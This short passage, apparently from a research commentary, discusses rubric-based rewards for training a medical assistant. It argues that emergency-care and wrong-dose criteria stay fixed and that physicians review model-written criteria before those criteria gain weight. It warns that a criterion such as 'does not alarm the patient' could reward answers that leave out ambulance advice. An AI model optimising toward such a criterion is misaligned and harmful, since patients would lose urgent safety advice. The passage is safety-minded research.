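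The medical assistant's rubric should therefore include criteria that no method can remove or replace, such as the advice to seek emergency care and the penalty for a wrong dose. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting such criteria but doesn't test this. Criteria that a model writes during training can start with small weights, and physicians can read a sample before the weights increase. They might reject a criterion such as "does not alarm the patient", which could separate the rollouts very well by penalizing the ones that include advice to call an ambulance.
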